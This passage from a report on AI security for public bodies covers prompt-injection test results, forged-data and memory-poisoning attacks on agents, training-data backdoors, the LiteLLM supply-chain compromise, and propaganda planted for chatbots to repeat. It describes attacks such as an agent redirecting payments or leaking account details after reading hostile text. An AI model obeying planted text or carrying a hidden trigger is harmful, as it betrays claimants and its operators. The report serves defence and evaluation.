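These rates may overstate the danger in one respect, because the competitors could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they needed to cause. But they also understate it, because they exclude attacks that caused harm but left a visible clue. A clue in a summary does little for a claimant if nobody reads it until the day after the payment has gone to a thief. Including those attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, and the most resistant models did so in 1 to 3%.

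The competition also showed that models share weaknesses. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios. When the researchers took attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. An attack developed against a strong model is therefore likely to work against an office that bought a weaker one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that the organisers have repeated the competition several times in 2026, with government institutes from the United Kingdom and the United States among their partners.

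The number of attempts matters a lot when comparing figures. The table gives results developers published in their system cards (reports on a model's pre-release tests) or similar documents. The news sites VentureBeat and The Decoder (in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*) reported the figures for Anthropic's models.

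| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen, without added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| | Programming | 200 | 0% |
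| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan's indirect injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (summer 2026) | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | GPT-Red's direct injections | Average per attempt | 0.05% |

An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed. Against Opus 4.5, the success rate rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 63% for 100 attempts, though it would have reached 99% if the attempts were independent. The success rate also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a programming test, but most attacks succeeded when it operated software through a screen. A council that plans to let an agent click through its old case-management software should therefore not rely on results from programming tests.

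Results from different tests can't be used to rank models. Buyers would need results from the same test run on every model, which developers do not provide. In a comparison made after Opus 4.8 came out, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of use. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 covered one kind, with a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

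### What has improved since the adaptive-attack study

The figures for two of Anthropic's models, which fell from 5.5% for one to 2.0% for the other, can be fairly compared because both models faced the same test with the same number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

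OpenAI's progress came from a change in training. Nasr and colleagues had argued that training on a fixed list of attacks teaches a model to resist the attacks on that list, and that in earlier work on image recognition, only training that kept generating new attacks gave real protection. OpenAI now uses a similar method. It trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red when an attack worked and the defenders when they resisted it and still finished their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

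One type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, the new model failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. OpenAI also checked that the model had not become safer by refusing legitimate work, and found its general abilities unchanged.

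Other attackers might succeed more often than the 0.05% in the table, because GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, the same attacker that tested it. Success rates can vary widely between attackers. In OpenAI's copy of the competition, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI does not share GPT-Red, but others could train a similar attacker.

False data that contains no instruction can still mislead a model that is better at resisting hidden instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied such attacks in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. In the benefits office, the thief's email might imitate the layout that the software uses to separate messages. The model then mistakes part of it for a second email, in which a team leader confirms the new bank details. The agent carries on with its proper task but relies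 on a confirmation that the thief invented.

In tests by Choi and colleagues, planted instructions succeeded against the best defences for agents at most 0.7% of the time, while forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time. Forged data is harder to block in a language model than in an SQL database. A database recognises only exact characters as separators between items, so software can neutralise those characters in whatever a visitor types. Choi and colleagues found that language models often accept a rough imitation of a separator, even after software has neutralised it.

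### Whether the flaw is permanent

The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in web browsers, based on a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This is the best result so far for those who expect developers to contain the problem, but it doesn't rule out some remaining risk. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might set up, a true attack success rate of 1% would still produce a score of zero about 27% of the time. Real attackers also look for scenarios that nobody tested, rather than choosing at random. The test covered Anthropic's own software and safeguards, so the result may not hold for an agent that a council's contractor builds on the same model.

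David C's account of the cause still holds. None of the training described here gives a model a separate channel for instructions, so a low rate of successful attacks reflects only the attacks people have tried. OpenAI similarly conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. David C's prediction is less certain, since a future kind of model might keep instructions and data apart, but a public body buying a system now cannot rely on that.

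Successful attacks can become rare even if the underlying flaw is permanent, and more recent evidence makes this look more likely. Whether rare is good enough depends on what the system does. If an attack succeeds against 2% of scenarios after 15 attempts, an office could probably accept that in a tool that sorts letters into queues, where a clerk would notice a misplaced letter and move it. The same rate would be alarming in an agent that can redirect payments, because one month of somebody else's rent would cover the postage for many attempts.

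The two camps also disagree less about remedies than about the prospects for solving the problem. Dziemian and colleagues, several of whom work for the companies that build the models, call for protections in the surrounding system as well as better training. David C favours designing an office's permissions so that a model reading a stranger's text has no more privileges than the stranger. The Instagram attack supports both views, because it failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication regardless of whether the assistant complied.

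## Poisoned data, altered models and compromised suppliers

An attacker who alters part of the AI system before the benefits office installs it may need to succeed only once, whereas a thief who hides instructions in a letter needs them to work on the model each time. The system's supply chain consists of its parts and the people and companies that provide them. These parts include the text used to train the model, the model file, the software around it, the documents the system retrieves and the notes it keeps.

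### Poisoned training data

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a huge collection, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples of how it should behave, such as good replies to claimants. An attacker can poison pretraining by controlling web pages that the developer will collect, and fine-tuning by writing or altering some of the examples.

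The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A backdoored model might assess claims correctly for years but approve any claim that contains an unusual phrase the attacker chose.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest experiment of its kind. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

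The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with an excerpt from a genuine document, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

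The 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The team measured the effect by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly garbled text, and the trigger raised the score by more than 200. The attack failed with 100 documents.

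One person could publish 250 web pages in an afternoon, so a model's size is poor protection. But the experiment is weak evidence that somebody could redirect a benefit payment this way. The backdoors made the models produce gibberish, and Anthropic describes them as simple and low-stakes. The leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

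Fine-tuning may matter more to a council that adapts a model to its own work. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing assistant to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They note that developers often obtain fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers know less about how practical that would be. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data more readily.

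The success of a poisoning attack can depend on the percentage of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned documents. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack in which 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. A developer therefore cannot assume that fewer than 250 poisoned documents are safe.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

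Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can activate poisoned data that had no effect on its own.

Researchers instructed a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. Its answers were plain lists of numbers with no German in them. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and the copy never answered ordinary questions in German. They then repeated the training with 100,000 extra lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After this training, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

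Longer training does not explain the result. The same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model link German to the name Michael rather than to the number task. Every poisoned example contained both the task and the name, so those examples could not show which of the two went with German. Training tended to link German to the task, which is absent from an ordinary question from Michael. The clean lists showed the same task without German, which left the name as the only explanation.

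The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. The poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on graded tasks under a standing instruction that asked it only to pass the grading. With clean examples added, the rate of harmful or hostile answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under that instruction but did not change under a normal one.

Suppose a council buys 5,000 sample replies from a contractor. It trains a trial model on them, finds nothing wrong and then mixes them with 100,000 of its own letters. Training on the mixture could create a backdoor that training on either set alone would not, and a reviewer who read every sample might see nothing suspicious. The council would therefore need to test the model trained on the final mixture.

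An attacker would find this hard to arrange, because the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data closely in task and format, and too few poisoned examples had no effect. But a contractor who supplies sample replies to a council would know quite well what the council's other letters look like. Most of the experiments used models with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

### Why ordinary tests can miss a backdoor

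Even a test of the final model may miss a backdoor, because it only covers the inputs the testers chose. If the office tries 10,000 old letters and none contains the trigger phrase, a backdoored model can pass as easily as a sound one. Testing more old letters won't help if the attacker has never used the phrase in one.

Guessing the trigger is no easier. If it consists of three particular words in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a second would need almost four years to try them all. Getting close to the trigger doesn't help much, because the models Souly and colleagues tested mostly behaved normally when given phrases that resembled it. The poisoned fine-tuned models also did about as well on general ability tests as unpoisoned models.

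A tester who knows what the attacker wants can look for that outcome more directly, for example by looking for claims that the model approved in breach of the rules. This works only after somebody has used the trigger, so the office would detect the fraud too late to prevent it.

### Model files, software packages and plug-ins

The trained model is a file of parameters, which some offices run on their own servers and others use on a supplier's. To replace it with a backdoored version, an attacker needs access to the publisher's account on a download site or write access to the server that holds the file. Some older file formats can also contain code that runs when the software loads the model, which lets an attacker take over the server as well. Newer formats prevent this by storing only data, but an attacker can still alter the parameters.

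Most of the software around the model consists of packages, reusable pieces of code that programmers download from public collections. A package may rely on dozens of others, and an attacker who steals one maintainer's publishing key can deliver malicious code to everyone who installs the next version.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of packages for the programming language Python. LiteLLM is a free package that gives programs a single way to use more than 100 language models, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM*. The official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. That compromise exposed the key for publishing LiteLLM. In *litellm pypi packages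 compromised, infostealer added*, a message to a public security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) warned that the attackers seemed to be using Trivy to get into several packages.

The malicious code searched the computer for passwords and digital keys, including those for databases, code stores and cloud servers, and sent them to the attackers. Willison (2026) explained in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python runs automatically, so installing the package was enough to expose a programmer who never used it. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded the package.

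The malicious versions were available for at least two hours, according to Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer*, and LiteLLM gets about three million downloads a day. That would mean about 250,000 downloads in two hours, though many would be repeat installations by automated systems or requests for older versions. Sonatype, which sells security software, says its tools blocked the malicious versions within seconds. Others noticed the attack because of a bug in the attackers' code. Trend Micro, another security company, reports that the bug made the code start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machines. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on for much longer.

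Deleting the package did not solve the problem, because the attackers still had the keys. Safety's *PyPI package with 3.6m daily downloads is compromised* advised victims to isolate the machine, remove anything the attackers had left running and replace every password and key on it. If the benefits office had installed version 1.82.8 on the server that runs its agent, the attackers could have taken the agent's password for the case database and used it to open claimants' files without attacking the model.

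Plug-ins create a similar dependence on outsiders. A plug-in connects an AI system to another service, such as an address lookup. Whoever controls the plug-in can keep the data the system sends, return false results or add malicious instructions to the plug-in's description, which the model reads. If the plug-in runs on its developer's server, its behaviour and description can change after the office has approved it, even if nobody at the office installs anything.

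### Retrieved documents and stored memory

An attacker can poison retrieval just by placing a document where the system searches, such as a shared folder, a staff wiki or a public website. Retrieval software commonly converts each document and question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the documents closest to the question. The attacker therefore writes a page that closely matches a question users are likely to ask.

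In the benefits office, that question might be what evidence a claimant needs to change bank details. A dishonest contractor with access to the staff wiki adds a page saying that an email is enough. Like the forged email from a team leader described earlier, the page contains no instruction for a filter to catch. The agent then applies the false rule to every case for which it retrieves the page. (Propagandists use the same weakness against public chatbots, as the next section describes.)

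The office can stop this by deleting the page and any copies in the search index. If a model has already been trained on a poisoned document, deleting the document does not remove its effect, which is spread across the model's parameters. The supplier would have to retrain the model or try to weaken the backdoor with further training.

An attack can persist in an agent's memory and affect later tasks. Suppose a thief writes to an office in a claimant's name, asking it to copy future letters to her brother, but gives the thief's own address. The agent saves this as a note. Three months later the real claimant reports a new bank account, and the agent sends the thief a copy of its reply, including the account number. The log for that day shows an ordinary letter and an agent following its own note. Investigators can trace the cause only if the note records which letter it came from. If they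 restore the case file from a backup but don't correct the agent's memory, the agent will keep sending copies to the thief.

### What hashes, signatures and component lists prove

A file hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different code, and with modern hashing methods, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If the office records the hash of the model it tested, it can check every night that the server still holds the same file. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the test, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the model.

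A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. The publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed this exact file. That person could be the publisher, a dishonest employee or someone who stole the key.

A provenance record describes how a file was made. For a package, it names the source code and the computer that built it. For a model, it may name the training data and any earlier model the developer started from. If the data included 250 poisoned documents, an accurate record would name the collection that contained them but would not show that they were poisoned.

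A component list, or software bill of materials, names every package in a product and the version used. Some lists for AI systems also cover models and datasets. Once somebody discovers that a component is compromised, the list helps an office find the systems that contain it.

The LiteLLM attack illustrates the difference between these records.

| Record | Use against the malicious LiteLLM versions |
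|---|---|
| File hash | The download would match PyPI's copy, because the malicious file was the official one. It would not match a hash that an office had recorded for the last clean version, 1.82.6. |
| Signature | A check would fail unless the attackers could also sign files as the publisher. |
| Provenance record | A missing link to the source code would be a warning. Safety found no matching release on GitHub, where LiteLLM's developers publish their code. |
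| Component list | The office could find the affected machines quickly, but only after the discovery. |

An office that accepted only files whose hashes it had already recorded would have stayed on version 1.82.6 and avoided the attack. The same rule also delays fixes for known flaws, so someone still has to review new versions and approve them promptly.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

These records don't help a customer who distrusts the supplier, because the supplier can sign an altered model too. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) brought this problem before two federal courts.

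American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and formally did so in early March.

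The government gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum, arguing that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. It said the model might also get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would then depend on a "black box" from a hostile company, possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. The government also accused Anthropic of seeking a say in operational decisions and of becoming increasingly hostile in the press.

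Anthropic replied that it could not do what the government feared because, once a model was running on the department's systems, the company could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. It could change Claude only by supplying a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. Its two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety.

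The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had given it no fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and were discussing work with its newer model, Mythos. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

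The government had made a parallel designation under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it in Washington. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion held that the Department of War "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

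Anthropic's evidence largely rules out the fear of a remote off switch. It is weaker against the fear that the company might change the design of the next model, because the department's tests could miss a backdoor. But tests could miss one in any company's model, so this is a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular only if there is evidence about its intentions. Lin found no credible sign that the company would sabotage its product. The majority in Washington gave more weight to the department's judgement of a security risk.

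For civilian agencies, the immediate problem was losing the service. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to stop using them. A benefits office that lost its only model at short notice would need another one ready, or enough caseworkers to answer letters by hand.

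## False information planted for AI systems to repeat

False information on an ordinary website, like the page about eligibility rules described earlier, can get into an AI system's answers in two ways. A developer may train the system's model on the page, or the system's search tool may retrieve the page when somebody asks a question.

### Training and retrieval

The training route is slow because a developer has to collect a new page, train a model on it and release that model before the page can have any effect, which usually takes months. The effect then lasts as long as people use the model. A false claim about a war also has to compete with everything else the training text says about it, so this route suits states that can publish in bulk.

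*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that bulk publishing works. The researchers searched a public collection of Chinese web text, of the kind developers use for training, for passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the collection and 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

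The researchers then trained a small model further on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The model had little previous training on Chinese text, so a large commercial model would probably be harder to influence. Waight and colleagues think the influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional, but other governments could now seek it deliberately. Their tests of commercial models date mostly from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a member of the team, later found that newer models complete memorised phrases from state media substantially more often.

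The retrieval route is faster because a false page can affect answers as soon as a search tool finds it, though the effect ends once the tool stops returning the page. Miller (2026) points out in *AI Manipulation* that more than 50 companies already help businesses get their content into AI answers, and that propagandists can use the same techniques. He led a study at the think tank Demos that tested five models on material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under sanctions. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% served the operation's aim, and another 30.9% used its claims without warning that the source was illegitimate. The answers cited the material through 437 links, which made one source look like many.

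### Subjects with few reliable pages

A search tool can only choose among the pages that exist. Thousands of reliable pages report who won the last American presidential election, and they far outnumber the false ones. But when a propagandist invents a scandal, the propagandist's pages may be the only ones that mention it. Researchers call a subject with few reliable pages a data void. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, describes how a false story can spread across fringe sites until AI systems that summarise the web start repeating it.

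Public bodies deal with many such subjects. A council's hardship fund may have one official page, last updated two years ago, and no newspaper coverage. A fraudster who publishes a clearer page about the fund would have few other sources to compete with.

### The Pravda network

Pravda is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argued that the network's real audience was AI models.

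In early 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. All ten did so at least once, and seven cited the network's articles directly, according to UNITED24 Media.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure that April. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, asking each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

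The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard, based five on obscure Pravda stories and devoted three to claims that the press had widely debunked. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in answers to the questions about obscure stories. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their study left out six products that NewsGuard had tested. The 5% figure comes from 416 answers to only 13 questions, so it is weak evidence of how the systems would answer other questions.

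Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, rather than deliberate "grooming" of models, explain most of what they saw. Their results are evidence against the idea that Pravda has changed what models generally say about the war. But the two explanations overlap, because a propagandist can deliberately fill a data void or create one by inventing a story.

### Measurements from 2026

The largest test so far supports the lower figure. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a program that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with it, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

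*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports that models repeated pro-Kremlin claims in about 70% of answers. GDI asked only about subjects that pro-Kremlin sites covered and mainstream media did not. It analysed 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, and counted a claim as repeated even if the model added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% of all of Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's, both still far above Greene and Shapiro's figure.

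A member of the public who asks a chatbot about the war will therefore seldom get propaganda in reply. Staff whose job is to ask about obscure places and new rumours face a much higher risk than average.

Whether an AI system repeats a planted falsehood depends on the product as well as the question. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots, which debunked them about three-quarters of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse, and that Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time. A caseworker doing an ordinary web search can read such a summary without having chosen to use AI.

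### Slant that a developer builds in

A model's developer can also influence its political answers by selecting the training text, rewarding some answers over others or training the model to refuse certain subjects. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They turned 1,200 news stories into general questions without names or places, such as one about the social effects of layoffs, and asked each model every question in three written forms.

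| Language of the question | Chinese state propaganda: DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high | Anti-US slant: DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% | 5.00% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% | 2.42% | 0% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.42% | 0% |

The American model's 4.83% suggests that some of the slant comes from Chinese training text, regardless of who builds the model. The anti-US answers are stronger evidence of a difference between the developers. However, another OpenAI model scored the answers, and one person checked a sample of its judgements. Both tested models are also now old.

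Later tests found the same pattern in newer Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, found that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. That December CAISI reported that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which openly promotes American AI, so independent confirmation is useful. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten models treated the claims much like other political subjects, but the results for two Chinese developers' models showed signs of censorship.

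A public body cannot remove the slant by running the model on its own servers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship passed to distilled models, which were trained to imitate its answers. An office could buy one of these models under another name.

Choosing a model by its country of origin is not enough either. AP's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) describes a test in which Claude wrote a pamphlet criticising President Trump or King Charles, but declined to write one about the king of Thailand or China's leader. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared four related models and found that one adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian narratives least when asked in Russian. The version adapted for Russian users rejected them most strongly.

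### An analyst's briefing

GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, a claim GDI regards as false. Some answers said that Russia had taken it, while others attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry or said there was no evidence for it. A foreign ministry analyst with an hour to write a briefing on the front line in Ukraine could get any of these answers if she asked once, and would have no sign that the next answer might contradict it.

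Claude Sonnet 5 also repeated the claim, but added that every report came from Russian state media and that it had found no independent confirmation. That answer is useful only if the analyst keeps the warning when editing. In NPR's test, Meta AI did not express doubt about one false story until the sixth paragraph, where someone looking for one line to copy could easily miss it.

The analyst's wording also affects which sources an AI system cites. The Insider reports that in an earlier test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, 11% of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state-linked sources, compared with 24% of answers to manipulative ones. An analyst who already suspects that the village has fallen may well ask a leading question.

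If the ministry then publishes the briefing, other AI systems can retrieve the claim from a government website, where it looks far more reliable than it did on a propaganda site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents something similar on Wikipedia, where contributors cited Pravda sites as sources.

### Questions about voting and benefits

Citizens who ask AI systems how to vote are at greater risk from missing and outdated information than from planted stories. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for ISD, tested six models on voters' questions in ten American states. It found that 29% of the answers in English and 45% of those in Spanish were incomplete, outdated or wrong. In English, 12% of the answers could have seriously misled a voter, and Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day.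 But when questions contained false claims about election fraud, no model endorsed them more than 4% of the time in English.

Many of the ten states had recently changed their rules, so accuracy is probably better nationwide. It has also improved over time. In tests by the States United Democracy Center, an American non-profit organisation, the error rates of two AI products fell to zero in three states, CyberScoop reports. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, and a voter would have trouble noticing a missing name.

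Planted information may be a greater danger for benefits than for elections, because local schemes get less press coverage. A fraudster could publish a page about a council's hardship fund that tells applicants to email their bank details to an address he controls. If the council's chatbot searches the open web, it may repeat that address under the council's logo, and claimants who would have distrusted the page have good reason to trust the council.

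### Approved documents, visible sources and test questions

The council can prevent this by letting its chatbot answer only from documents that staff have approved. ChatGPT now uses a version of this method for questions about voting in the United States. It draws on information that Democracy Works compiles with state and local election officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that giving models selected evidence dramatically improved their fact-checking, while web search helped some models and did little for others.

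Approved documents can still be out of date, and a dishonest insider can alter them, as with the staff wiki described earlier. If the documents don't cover a question, the model may answer from its training, including any slant it learned, so the chatbot needs a way to decline and pass the question to a person. This method also can't help the analyst much, because nobody will have approved a document about a village that changed hands this morning.

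The office could block known propaganda sites for her. GDI tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Without the list, 30 of 34 answers involved those sites, and with it only one did. But the number of answers in which Claude agreed with the false claim rose from 10 to 13. The sample is too small to show that blocking increased agreement, but there is no sign that blocking helped.

Showing sources lets readers check an answer, provided the sources support it. NPR cites a study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited pages. Sources also need labels. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers cited a Pravda site without using it to back a false claim, and only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. Staff may not open the links anyway, because people tend to over-trust a machine's output.

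Staff can detect when a chatbot starts giving false answers by asking it test questions regularly and after every update. They first write down the correct answers, as ISD's researchers did from official sources. They need to test every language the public uses and repeat each question. If a chatbot gives a false answer one time in eight, and its answers are independent, asking once will miss the problem 87.5% of the time. Asking eight times will still miss it 34% of the time, and it takes 23 attempts to bring that below 5%. Asking 50 questions 23 times each in two languages produces 2,300 answers to check. Another model could check them first, but even a perfect check would cover only the subjects staff had thought of.

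The council can also fill the void by publishing a clear, current page about each scheme, in every language its residents use and in a form that search tools can read. ISD's researchers recommend this to election officials. It would also help residents who ask about the hardship fund on a commercial chatbot, where the council cannot control which documents the system retrieves.

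## Limiting what an AI system can reach and do

An attacker who deceives a model can do only what the system around the model permits. David C's rule is that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. He took the rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who writes to a benefits office can ask for a change but can't open a case file or redirect a payment, and the model reading the letter shouldn't be able to either.

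Ordinary software has to enforce the rule, because it applies the same check every time, however persuasive the letter is. Telling the model to leave bank details alone is not enough, since text in the letter might override the instruction. David C advises designers to imagine the attacker using every tool the model can call. With the benefits office's original agent, the attacker would have access to every file a caseworker can open.

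### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is that a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents at five levels, which the benefits office could use as follows:

- **Tools:** An agent that handles rent changes has no tool for changing bank details.
- **Steps:** The agent can use a tool only when the current step needs it, so it can't send a reply while it is still looking up a case.
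- **Details of the request:** The agent can update only the case that the letter concerns, and only with a plausible rent.
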